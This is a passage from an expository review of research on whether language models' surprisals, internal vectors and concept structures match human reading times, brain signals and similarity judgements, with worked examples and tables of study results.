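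The layer that suits ordinary reading is therefore the wrong one for garden-path sentences, and even the layer that suits those better doesn't account for them adequately. Choosing a different layer for each kind of sentence might improve the fit, but it would leave the main question open, because a model applies the same layers to every word and doesn't switch between them. The result agrees with eye-movement evidence that repairing a misread sentence takes time that surprisal doesn't capture.

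### Predicting reading times from whole vectors

The logit lens reduces each layer's state to a single number for each word. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) instead gave the regression the entire state. Their main model was mGPT, which has 24 layers with 2,048 numbers each. They tested it on data from readers of English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish.

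Predicting reading time from a vector differs from using surprisal in two ways. Surprisal theory defines its predictor in advance and predicts that higher values should slow reading. With a vector, the regression learns a separate weight for each of the 2,048 numbers, so it can use anything in them that happens to relate to reading time. The model also produces the vector after processing the current word, whereas surprisal depends on the prediction it made beforehand. The vector can therefore carry information about the word itself, such as its spelling or part of speech, regardless of how predictable the word was.

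Tsipidi and colleagues penalised large weights and tested the results on held-out data to keep the regressions from fitting noise. The table shows how much each predictor reduced the average squared error, in squared milliseconds, compared with a baseline of standard word properties. Larger reductions are better within each pair of columns. The vector results are for the best of the 24 layers.

| Data | First fixation: surprisal | First fixation: vector | Gaze duration: surprisal | Gaze duration: vector | Total time: surprisal | Total time: vector |
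|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Provo) | 2.3 | 17.9 | 40 | 57 | 291 | 198 |
| English (MECO) | 11.1 | 27.7 | 51 | 140 | 605 | 915 |
| Greek | 3.8 | 4.7 | 276 | 159 | 1,080 | 914 |
| Hebrew | 5.0 | 18.3 | 51 | 21 | 622 | 1,432 |
| Russian | 18.7 | 21.9 | 89 | 4 | 620 | 438 |
| Turkish | 2.6 | −3.7 | 187 | −14 | 1,643 | 973 |

Vectors predicted first fixations better than surprisal in every language except Turkish, usually when they came from one of the first five layers. They predicted gaze durations better only in English. Surprisal often predicted total reading time better, even though it is a single number and each vector has 2,048. The results varied a good deal between the ten parts of each dataset, so small differences in the table mean little.

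Unlike in the 2025 study, logit-lens surprisal here predicted gaze durations best in the last two layers in every language, including English. When Kuribayashi and colleagues tested multilingual models on 13 languages, they too found that the best layers were later than in their main experiment, and that larger models still fit worse in several languages. The advantage of early layers may therefore depend on the model as well as on the reader.

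Tsipidi and colleagues repeated the analysis with shuffled reading times, and the real ones generally gave much better results, which rules out pure chance. But they did not compare the model with an untrained network, so the result doesn't show that training matters. Brain research has the same problem, and researchers in that field have compared trained and untrained networks.

### How the N400 changes with model size

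For some time, the N400 seemed to contradict the decline in fit. *So Cloze yet So Far* (2021) cites several earlier studies in which surprisals from better language models predicted the size of the N400 better. *Revenge of the Fallen* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared N400 and reading-time data directly by testing 14 models on six datasets of each. The models had 130 million to 3 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text.

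Larger models fit significantly better on four of the six N400 datasets but significantly worse on four of the six reading datasets, including the Maze responses to Natural Stories. The Maze results are somewhat hard to reconcile with a simple account in which slow responses require more sophisticated predictions, because late layers predict them best but small models predict them better than large ones.

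Larger models tended to fit the reading data from Brothers and Kuperberg's experiment better, as they did the N400 data. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the design of the sentences may explain this. Brothers and Kuperberg wrote their sentences to vary how predictable a word was, as did the researchers behind all six N400 datasets. The reading data that larger models fit worse come mostly from stories, articles and other continuous texts.

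The layer results partly support this suggestion. On the filler sentences, which researchers also wrote for an experiment, late layers best predicted even self-paced reading times and gaze durations. But the measure matters too. In ZuCo, researchers recorded people's eye movements and brain signals while they read Wikipedia sentences, and the N400 still fit best at a later layer than gaze duration did. The N400 values there were tiny, so this is weak evidence on its own. The contrast between self-paced reading and Maze on Natural Stories is much larger, and both measures used the same texts.

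Michaelov and colleagues tested five Pythia transformers and nine newer recurrent networks (Mamba and RWKV), which must compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size. If this memory limit made a model more like a human reader, the recurrent networks should have predicted eye movements better than Pythia. Pythia predicted them at least as well at every model size, though the recurrent networks tended to predict the N400 better.

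### Brain scans and untrained networks

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain, typically with one measurement every two seconds. That is too slow to separate neighbouring words, but it shows which regions are active. Researchers usually predict the signal from a layer's whole vector:

predicted signal = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Researchers fit the regression weights on part of the data and correlate the predictions with the rest. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues found that larger models gave higher correlations, which many took as a sign that better language models work more like the brain. But larger models also have longer vectors, so the regression has more weights to adjust.

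Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, used untrained networks to separate the two explanations. They used vectors from Pythia models of different sizes, both fully trained and with their initial random weights, to predict three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI data. Vector length ranged from 512 to 5,120. They tested layers at four depths, which gave 20 comparisons.

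Vectors from larger untrained models also made better predictions on every dataset except one of the fMRI sets. A large random network mixes its recent inputs in so many ways that a regression can usually find some useful combination. Training improved the correlations, but this benefit shrank significantly with model size in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On the Provo reading times and both fMRI datasets, the benefit disappeared at a few billion parameters.

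Lin and colleagues interpret this as a possible mismatch between models and people that grows with size, but their results could also support a milder reading. The trained models' correlations generally rose with size too, though less than the untrained models' did. So the larger trained models did not predict the data worse in absolute terms, and a large enough untrained network may provide much of what made the smaller trained models useful. On either reading, a higher correlation from a larger model is poor evidence that its training has made it more like a brain.

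Another way to remove the advantage of longer vectors is to use the same number of units from every model. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this in *From Language to Cognition* (2025), selecting the units with a method modelled on how neuroscientists locate the brain's language network, the regions that specialise in language. Lin and colleagues report that the study found the match with brain data neither improved nor declined with model size. The match peaked early in training, then levelled off or fell. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this as models "outgrowing" the language network, since the models' abilities keep improving after the match stops improving.

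Surprisal avoids the problem of vector length because each model supplies one number per word. With surprisal, larger models fit fMRI data less well, as they do reading times. Only the N400 result, of the three brain results, favours larger models, and that result comes almost entirely from sentences that researchers constructed.

### What a linear mapping can establish

If a layer's vector predicts brain activity on new data better than an untrained network's does, then training has given the model some information that is related to the brain's response and that a weighted sum can extract. But such a result can come from quite simple properties. In one of the fMRI datasets that Lin and colleagues used, a sentence's length and its position in the passage were enough to give a correlation of 0.149 with brain activity. They cite work by Feghhi and colleagues in which these two properties accounted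 for most of an untrained GPT-2 XL's success in predicting the same data.

A good linear fit is also weak evidence of how the model organises its information. For example, a model might store two numbers for each animal, its size and how dangerous it is, and a brain region might respond to both. Multiplying all the sizes by 100 would make the distances between animals depend almost entirely on size, so the model would place a venomous snake next to a harmless one of the same length. An ordinary regression could divide the weight for size by 100 and predict exactly the same brain activity. It therefore cannot distinguish a model that groups animals by danger from one that groups them by size, although a direct comparison of similarities could.

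The regression also tests the match in only one direction, from model to brain. A model may contain thousands of distinctions that no person makes, and the regression can still fit well by giving them a weight of zero. A poor fit is just as hard to interpret, because the brain signal may be too noisy, or the model may hold the right information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

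## What a mismatch in surprisal can show about representations

When a model's surprisals fit reading times poorly, the cause may be its internal states or only the readout, the step that converts a state into word probabilities. A good fit is just as ambiguous, because very different states can produce nearly the same surprisals.

### One state, two sets of surprisals

The readout gives every candidate word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Before the second step, one can divide all the scores by a number called the temperature, T:

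P(word) = e^(score / T) / Σ e^(score / T), summed over all candidate words

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. Suppose a model's state gives three candidate words scores of 4, 2 and 0.

| Score | Probability, T = 1 | Surprisal, T = 1 (bits) | Probability, T = 2 | Surprisal, T = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
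| 2 | 0.12 | 3.1 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 0.09 | 3.5 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes neither the model's internal state nor its ranking of the words. But at 4 milliseconds per bit, it cuts the predicted difference in reading time between the least and most likely words from 23 milliseconds to 12.

If temperature only stretched or shrank the differences between words, a regression could cancel its effect by changing the number of milliseconds per bit. It also adds a term that depends on the alternatives:

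surprisal at T = surprisal / T + log₂ Σ P(word)^(1/T)

Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, illustrate this with two contexts in which the actual word has a probability of 0.8, and so a surprisal of 0.32 bits. The remaining 0.2 belongs to a single alternative in the first context and is split equally among four in the second. At temperature 2, the word's surprisal rises to 0.58 bits in the first context and to 1 bit in the second.

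They tried temperatures from 1 to 10 on four sizes of GPT-2 and three corpora. A temperature of about 2.5 to 3 worked best in almost every case, and larger models gained more. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models.

| Corpus | Best temperature, smallest | Increase in ΔLL, smallest | Best temperature, largest | Increase in ΔLL, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 2.75 | 23% | 3.25 | 43% |
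| Natural Stories | 2.5 | 60% | 2.5 | 89% |
| Brown | 2.5 | 14% | 2.75 | 24% |

The models' confidence was about right for predicting text but too high for predicting reading effort. A model is well calibrated if the words to which it gives a probability of 0.3 turn up 30 percent of the time. Calibration improved slightly with model size, but setting the temperature to fit reading effort made it much worse. For the smallest GPT-2 on Dundee, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.4 to 28.7 percentage points.

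Most of the gain came from words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, so it does not by itself show that people have flatter expectations. As an invented example, suppose that the added term in the formula is 6 bits for every token, and that a rare word has 14 bits of surprisal. At temperature 2, its surprisal falls to 7 + 6 = 13 bits if it is a single token, but rises to 2 × (3.5 + 6) = 19 bits if it is two tokens of 7 bits each. A higher temperature therefore gives a word more surprisal if it is split, and the split words are mostly long or rare ones that people read slowly anyway.

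Liu and colleagues think the improvement is probably an artefact of this kind. Alternatively, readers may underestimate the probability of rare words, many of which happen to be split. On Dundee, the regression's errors shrank about four times as much for names as for other words, which fits both explanations. To tell which is right, researchers would have to retrain GPT-2 with a vocabulary in which every word of the reading corpora is a single token.

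The model's states were the same at every temperature, so ΔLL can rise by as much as 89 percent without any change in what the model represents.

### Similar probabilities from different states

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which two models have similar probabilities but may have different states. Its proofs cover a large class of models that includes GPT-2. These models score each word by taking the product of the word's vector and the state for the current context.

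If two such models give every word exactly the same probability in every context, their states can differ only by an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. The proof also requires that the states and word vectors use every dimension. This condition is easy to satisfy when a model has tens of thousands of tokens and only about a thousand dimensions.

That result offers limited reassurance, because a stretch can change which items lie closest together, as in the example of the venomous and harmless snakes. Reading times are also far from showing that two sets of probabilities are identical, since they provide only one noisy number per context, for the word that follows it.

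When the probabilities are only nearly identical, even the linear relation can disappear. Suppose two models are almost certain of the correct next word in every context, but the states that lead to "cat" lie near those that lead to "dog" in one model and near those that lead to "bus" in the other. This affects only how the tiny remaining probability is divided among the wrong words, so the models hardly differ by the usual measure, relative entropy. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of this kind and show that the difference in output can shrink towards zero while no linear transformation relates the two sets of states. The models differ in the probabilities they assign to words that did not occur, which surprisal leaves out because it depends only on the probability of the word that did.

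The proof shows what is possible, but not how common it is. In experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers that had similar accuracy but quite dissimilar states. On artificial data, however, wider networks tended to have more similar states.

*Surprisal is Not a Theory* looks for such differences in language models that psycholinguists commonly use. It uses GPT-2 and a Pythia model of similar size to compute the probabilities of about 52,000 completions that people gave for 3,085 sentence beginnings. The two models' probabilities correlated at 0.92. Under the logit lens, however, Pythia's probabilities for these words rose gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. The models' early predictions also differed. For a sentence about an ecosystem "suffering from the effects of" something, an early layer of Pythia produced mostly strings of brackets,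 while the first layer of GPT-2 produced words such as "the" and "a".

Part of this contrast may come from the lens. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score output words, so its early states decode into words easily. Pythia uses separate vectors for the two steps, and its early layers may hold similar information in a form that the output step cannot decode. The experiment shows that two models can compute similar surprisals in different ways, but not that they have different concepts.

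### Word counts and concepts

A bigram model computes the surprisal of "candy" after "steals" from counts of words and word pairs, without representing theft, sweets or an owner. Yet *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* reports that neural models fit reading times best when their surprisals resemble those computed from such counts. The paper also cites evidence that counts of two- and three-word sequences may improve predictions that already include a neural model's surprisal.

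A researcher could extract something like meaning from the bigram model's table of counts. "Cat" and "dog" tend to come before the same words, so their rows are similar. But the model never uses this similarity, because it looks up "cat" without consulting the row for "dog". If a representation is a state that a system uses in further processing, the model does not represent cats and dogs as similar. As Oh and Linzen point out, it also cannot generalise to new combinations. If "steals" never came before "cassowaries" in the training text, the count for that pair is zero, even if "steals" often came before the names of other birds.

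A good fit to reading times is thus compatible with having no concepts at all.

### The tautology argument

Fit is a weaker test still if researchers can choose the model after seeing the reading times. In July 2026, Cotterell showed that for any pattern of difficulty whatsoever, some language model has surprisals that match it. The construction starts from the difficulty of each possible next word:

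P(word | context) = 2^(−difficulty(word)) / Σ 2^(−difficulty), summed over all possible next words

Cotterell uses powers of *e*, but the base makes no difference. As an unrealistic example, suppose that only three words could follow "The cat sat on the" and that people found the most sensible one hardest to read.

| Word | Difficulty | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 0.08 | 3.7 |
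| sofa | 2 | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| xylophone | 1 | 0.62 | 0.7 |

Every surprisal is 0.3 below the difficulty. Surprisal theory allows a baseline that varies with the context, so it fits these invented readers perfectly.

The probabilities must also describe sentences that eventually end. An upper limit on the difficulty of finishing a sentence is enough to ensure this. Readers spend extra time at the end of a sentence, but Cotterell notes that this time does not appear to grow with the sentence's length.

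The construction is even easier with ordinary reading data, because each context in a normal text has only one next word. One could give that word whatever probability matches its reading time and spread the remaining probability over words that nobody read.

Researchers could test surprisal theory in practice because they had separate grounds for choosing a model, based on how well it predicted text. This relies on what Cotterell calls the corpus assumption, that the reader's probabilities are those of the process that produced the text. A model closer to that process should then also fit reading times better, and the decline in fit contradicts this prediction. Cotterell admits that the argument has gaps, because even the largest models may still be some way from the true statistics of text, and a different corpus, such as recorded conversation, might give better estimates of a reader's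 expectations.

Cotterell wants to replace the corpus assumption with a model of the reader based on evidence other than reading times. Cotterell compares this to Newton's second law, under which force equals mass times acceleration. The law would be empty if a force were defined as whatever made the equation true. It has content because separate laws, such as the law of gravitation, determine the forces in advance.

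Existing proposals are only partial solutions. Hahn and colleagues' 2022 model calculates which words a reader with limited memory should retain, which gives it an independent basis, but it still takes its probabilities from GPT-2. Other researchers train models on the amount and kind of language that children hear. With so little text, much of the result depends on the network's design, which would need its own justification. Adults also may not read according to the statistics of the speech they heard as children.

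How researchers arrived at a model therefore matters when its fit is used as a test of human likeness. If they fine-tuned it on reading times, a good fit to those times is no evidence that it resembles a reader. Cotterell regards the GPT-2 fine-tuned on garden-path sentences as an example of explaining away an anomaly after the fact. That seems somewhat harsh, since the experiment did test something. The training carried over to a type of sentence it had not included but largely failed for a memory effect, and either result could have been different.

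*Surprisal is Not a Theory* objects more generally to choosing models by their fit, because each model computes its probabilities differently and so amounts to a different hypothesis about the reader. Cotterell replies that this argument would rule out every test of an abstract theory, since any such test has to use some particular model.

The paper's most troubling example is an error in the data. In May 2025, the maintainers of the Natural Stories corpus, which over 120 papers cite, announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were misaligned by one word. Surprisal had seemed to predict these times well, perhaps because of spillover. A measure that can give good results when it is matched to the wrong word is an imprecise tool for studying how a reader interpreted the right one. The decline in fit also appears in eye-tracking data, so it does not depend on this corpus.

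### Measures that include meaning

Ordinary surprisal treats all words as unrelated. If a reader expects "couch", equally probable words such as "sofa" and "piano" have the same surprisal, even though "sofa" means almost the same thing as "couch". Two newer measures take such similarities into account.

Similarity-adjusted surprisal, from *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, gives a word credit for the probability of words like it:

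adjusted surprisal(word) = −log₂ Σ similarity(word, other) × P(other | context)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including the word itself. Similarity ranges from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for equivalent ones. If every word resembles only itself, the result is ordinary surprisal. Information value instead measures how far a word is, on average, from what could have come next:

information value(word) = Σ distance(word, other) × P(other | context)

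When distance is 1 minus similarity, the two measures rank words in the same order from closest to farthest. In an invented example, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.9 to "couch", and "piano" has a similarity of 0.2 to both.

| Word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Adjusted surprisal (bits) | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| sofa | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
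| piano | 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.72 |

These measures come closest to using reading times to test concepts, because their predictions depend on which words a system treats as similar. If similarities taken from a model improve the predictions, the model's groupings have something in common with the reader's.

In *Information Value*, Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023) introduced the measure for whole sentences and turns in a conversation. They had language models write up to 100 alternatives for each and measured how far the actual text was from them in wording, in grammar (the sequence of parts of speech) and in meaning (the distance between sentence vectors). They then correlated these distances with reading times and with people's ratings of how acceptable a sentence or reply was. The table gives the best version of each measure. For ratings, a more negative correlation is better.

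| Data | Information value | Best type of distance | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, telephone conversations | −0.70 | Meaning | −0.51 |
| Ratings, written dialogues | −0.58 | Meaning | −0.46 |
| Ratings, Wikipedia sentences | −0.23 | Grammar | −0.56 |
| Reading times, Provo | 0.42 | Grammar | 0.50 |
| Reading times, Brown | 0.22 | Wording | 0.22 |

Distance in meaning predicted well which replies people found acceptable, but the task favoured it because nine out of ten replies were random turns from elsewhere in the corpus, and most were presumably off topic. For reading times, wording and grammar mattered more than meaning. Giulianelli and colleagues did not find that information value became less predictive as models grew, which is relevant to the decline in fit.

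*Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* applied both measures to single words and tested whether they improved the fit of a regression that already included ordinary surprisal. Probabilities and word vectors came from the smallest GPT-2. The table shows the change in ΔLL, in thousandths of a nat, from adding similarity-adjusted surprisal. Asterisks mark significant results.

| Corpus | Similar meaning, ignoring context | Similar meaning in context | Same part of speech | Similar spelling |
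|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 5.0* | 3.2* | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| Dundee | 1.3* | 0.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Brown | −0.2 | −0.4 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Provo | −1.8* | 0.4 | 8.6 | −1.5 |

Similarity in meaning improved the predictions on two corpora, made no real difference on Brown and slightly worsened them on Provo. Even on Dundee, the gain is only about a twelfth of what ordinary surprisal contributes. The two corpora where it helped have the longest texts, averaging more than 1,000 words, compared with about 50 in Provo. This may be because readers of a longer text have a firmer idea of what is coming, but four corpora are too few to rule out differences in style or topic as the explanation.

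Vectors that ignore the context worked better than vectors that reflect it. This could mean that readers compare words quickly and shallowly. But vectors computed in context also contain much information about the rest of the sentence, which may make the words themselves harder to compare.

Brain signals show a clearer effect of meaning. *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* compared predictors on 1,726 words from English novels, each in a single-sentence context. Information value predicted the N400 better than surprisal did, but surprisal was the best predictor of reading times. The N400 may therefore be a more sensitive test of concepts than reading speed.

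### Knowledge, memory, readout or concepts

A mismatch in surprisal is strongest as evidence about what the model and the reader know. In one of Oh and Linzen's examples, Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington. A reader who has never heard of Carrington may still understand what an astronomer is. That reader and the model could share the concept and still differ widely in surprisal, because the model knows of more astronomers.

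Similarly, a model that has memorised the Declaration of Independence will give its words very low surprisals, but those surprisals show nothing about how it represents equality or government. Grammar provides a similar case. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty", and Oh and Linzen report that transformers make this kind of error much less often. People who make it still have the concept of a plural but have taken the wrong noun as the subject.

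The readout accounts for some of the mismatch, but probably not all of it. Raising the temperature narrowed the gap between small and large GPT-2 models without closing it. Lin and colleagues bypassed the readout by using the models' vectors, and training still contributed less in larger models. They also checked whether the larger models had reached the limit that noisy data allow, and found that on Natural Stories these models were far below it. Something in the vectors may therefore fit people less well as models grow. But the vectors also contain the extra knowledge and the exact memory of earlier words, so the worse fit need not involve concepts.

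Evidence about concepts is the scarcest. The small gains from similarity-adjusted surprisal suggest that the word similarities in GPT-2 overlap with those readers perceive, at least on longer texts. But these gains come from the smallest GPT-2, while the decline in fit concerns much larger models. A more direct test would keep the small model's word probabilities and take only the similarities from increasingly large models. If the predictions of reading effort then got worse with size, the cause could not be the larger models' ability to predict the next word or the sharpness of their probabilities, and a difference in how they group words would become a serious explanation. Using people's similarity ratings in the same formula would show how much human groupings could improve the predictions.

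## Direct comparisons of human and model concepts

When researchers compare concepts directly instead of through reading times, they find that models sort objects into much the same broad categories as people do. Models match people less closely on sensory and physical qualities, and on which members of a category are typical. Larger models don't consistently match people better or worse than smaller ones.

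### Ratings, odd ones out and similarity matrices

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how similar two things are, such as a dog and a wolf, on a scale from 1 to 7. People use such scales differently, so many researchers prefer the odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, say a dog, a wolf and a kettle, and picks the one least like the others. Someone who picks the kettle is treating the dog and the wolf as the most similar pair. Researchers show the same two objects with many different third objects, and measure their similarity as the share of trials in which people pick the third object.

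A chat model can answer the same question in words. For a model that can't, researchers compare its vectors for the three objects, find the most similar pair and count the remaining object as its choice.

Researchers also have people and models rate single words on features, such as how strongly one experiences a flower by smell. They then use representational similarity analysis to compare all the features together. They treat each word's ratings as a vector, compute the distance between every pair of words, and correlate the distances from a person's ratings with those from the model's.

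The ratings in this example are invented and run from 0 to 5.

| Word | Person: smell | Person: taste | Model: smell | Model: taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| noodles | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| roses | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The person's distance between pasta and roses is √((3 − 5)² + (5 − 0)²) = 5.4. A full matrix of distances has nine cells, but three compare a word with itself and the other six contain each pair twice, which leaves three distances. The table ranks them from closest to furthest.

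| Pair | Person's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta, noodles | 1.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 2 |
| noodles, roses | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| pasta, roses | 5.4 | 3 | 2.2 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation compares the ranks, where d is the difference in rank for a pair and n is the number of pairs:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 4) / (3 × 8) = −0.5

The model puts pasta closest to roses, while the person puts it closest to noodles. Yet the model's ratings on each feature correlate well with the person's (0.69 for smell and 0.98 for taste). Comparing whole matrices can therefore reveal a disagreement that comparing one feature at a time misses. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 48 objects give 1,128 pairs.

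### Objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues ran the odd-one-out task on 1,854 everyday objects. The objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, so the researchers used only the 4.7 million for which human choices already existed. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as the human participants had.

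Du and colleagues used each set of choices to derive 66 dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", and gave every object a weight on each dimension. They chose the weights that best predicted which object would be the odd one out.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (chance is 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
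| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

Two dimensions counted as a match if their correlation was above 0.4. With so many objects, a correlation that high is very unlikely to be due to chance, but two dimensions correlated at 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance.

The human dimensions included colours and shapes, such as "red" and "tubular", that the models mostly lacked. The models had narrower categories, such as frozen treats and headwear. In some triplets, people chose by colour where GPT-3.5 chose by a property such as "protective". Part of this difference comes from the input, because GPT-3.5 was given only descriptions. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimensions for particular colours.

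A network trained only on images differs from people in the opposite way. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared the same human choices with those of VGG-16, an image classifier. Most human dimensions concerned what an object is or does, while many of the network's concerned how it looks. Four other vision networks showed the same bias. A text model and a vision network could therefore get the same overall score for similarity to people while differing from them in opposite ways.

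The measured similarity between human and model concepts can also depend on how the model is tested. Du and colleagues asked two open models to choose the odd one out, and separately derived choices from the models' vectors. For Llama 3.1, the similarity matrices from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.55, though both matched the human matrix about equally well (0.51 and 0.49). For Qwen2-VL, the choices it gave when asked matched people's much better than those derived from its vectors (0.70 against 0.42). Those vectors came only from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, so they left out whatever its language component adds.

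### Words and the senses

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), four models rated about 4,442 words on 18 features. Seven features were general, such as how pleasant or easy to imagine something is. Six concerned the senses, and five the parts of the body used in actions. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

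People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people as much as people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Type of feature | Number of features | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
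| Actions | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Representational similarity analysis gave similar results, except that the two GPT models' correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general features. Their correlation was about 0.21 lower for actions. For PaLM and Gemini, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and actions. The clearest gap common to both model families is in actions. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because texts describe movements less often or because people learn about them mainly by moving.

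GPT-4 and Gemini had been trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features connected with vision. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation between model and human ratings of how easy a word is to imagine rose from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. How strongly a feature is connected with vision explained about 70 percent of the variation in improvement between the GPT models, but only 26 percent between PaLM and Gemini. The companies also changed much else between these models, so training on images is a plausible but unproven cause of the improvement.

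Models that match people's ratings may not match people on other tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people listed the properties of concepts and repeated them with 21 models, including leading commercial ones. For abstract concepts, the models differed greatly and consistently from people in how much their answers drew on bodily and emotional experience. Yet two Gemma 3 models contained internal features related to such experience, so a model may have the relevant information without using it as a person would.

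### Categories and their typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

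They first used the k-means algorithm to divide each model's word vectors into as many groups as people had used. They scored how well the models' groups matched the human ones from 0, the overlap expected by chance, to 1, for identical groups. The models' input vectors, which represent a word before any context is processed, scored about 0.45 on average, and their best layers about 0.55.

The results for typicality were much weaker. If a model represented typicality as people do, its vector for "bird" should be closer to "robin" than to "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality than the input vectors.

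Shani and colleagues explain the difference by compression. They scored each way of grouping the items by adding two costs:

cost = bits needed to record the groups + average squared distance of items from their group's centre

The number of bits is log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ (size × log₂ size), where N is the number of items and the sum covers all groups. Eight animals in a single group need 0 bits, two groups of four need 1, and eight separate animals need 3. Larger groups need fewer bits, but their members lie further from the centre.

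The models' groups always had a lower, and so better, score than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are inefficient but useful. However, the comparison favours the models because k-means selects groups whose members lie close to the centre, and human categories were never chosen to minimise that distance. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference, since they do not depend on this score.

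Other ways of extracting concepts from models give a closer match to human concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took vectors from models while they inferred a concept from a prompt. These vectors predicted human judgements well and resembled brain activity. Next-word prediction can evidently produce much of the structure of human concepts, even if a word's vector on its own doesn't show it.

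### Training vision models on human judgements

The studies so far measure existing agreement, but Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to increase it in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They suspected that vision models recognise similar things well, such as two breeds of dog, but miss broader relations, such as that dogs and fish are both animals.

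Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large vision model to reproduce people's existing choices of the odd one out among three images. The adjusted model matched the human choice 61.7 percent of the time, and disagreement among people limited any model to about 66.7 percent. They then used this model to compute choice probabilities for triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and trained other vision models to reproduce those probabilities.

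To test the result, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices at three levels. The table shows how often models made the same choice as most people.

| Type of triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Things on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

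A model's score can exceed the rate at which people agree with one another, because the model only has to match the majority and individuals often depart from it. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour or texture before the training, and near other animals afterwards.

This pattern helps to reconcile the vision results with those of Shani and colleagues, who found that language models were good at broad categories and poor at details. Categories such as "bird" and "furniture" are close to the boundary level, where untrained vision models also did well. Both kinds of model seem to agree with people better at that level than within a category. The vision models did worst on the relations above that level, which the language study did not test separately.

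The training also strengthened the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times, although the models were not trained on those times. For triplets of broadly different things, it rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. The models mostly became better at other tasks too. When they had only one example of each class to learn from, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Kiegeland and colleagues, by contrast, had to train GPT-2 directly on reading times to improve its fit, and it usually became worse at predicting text.

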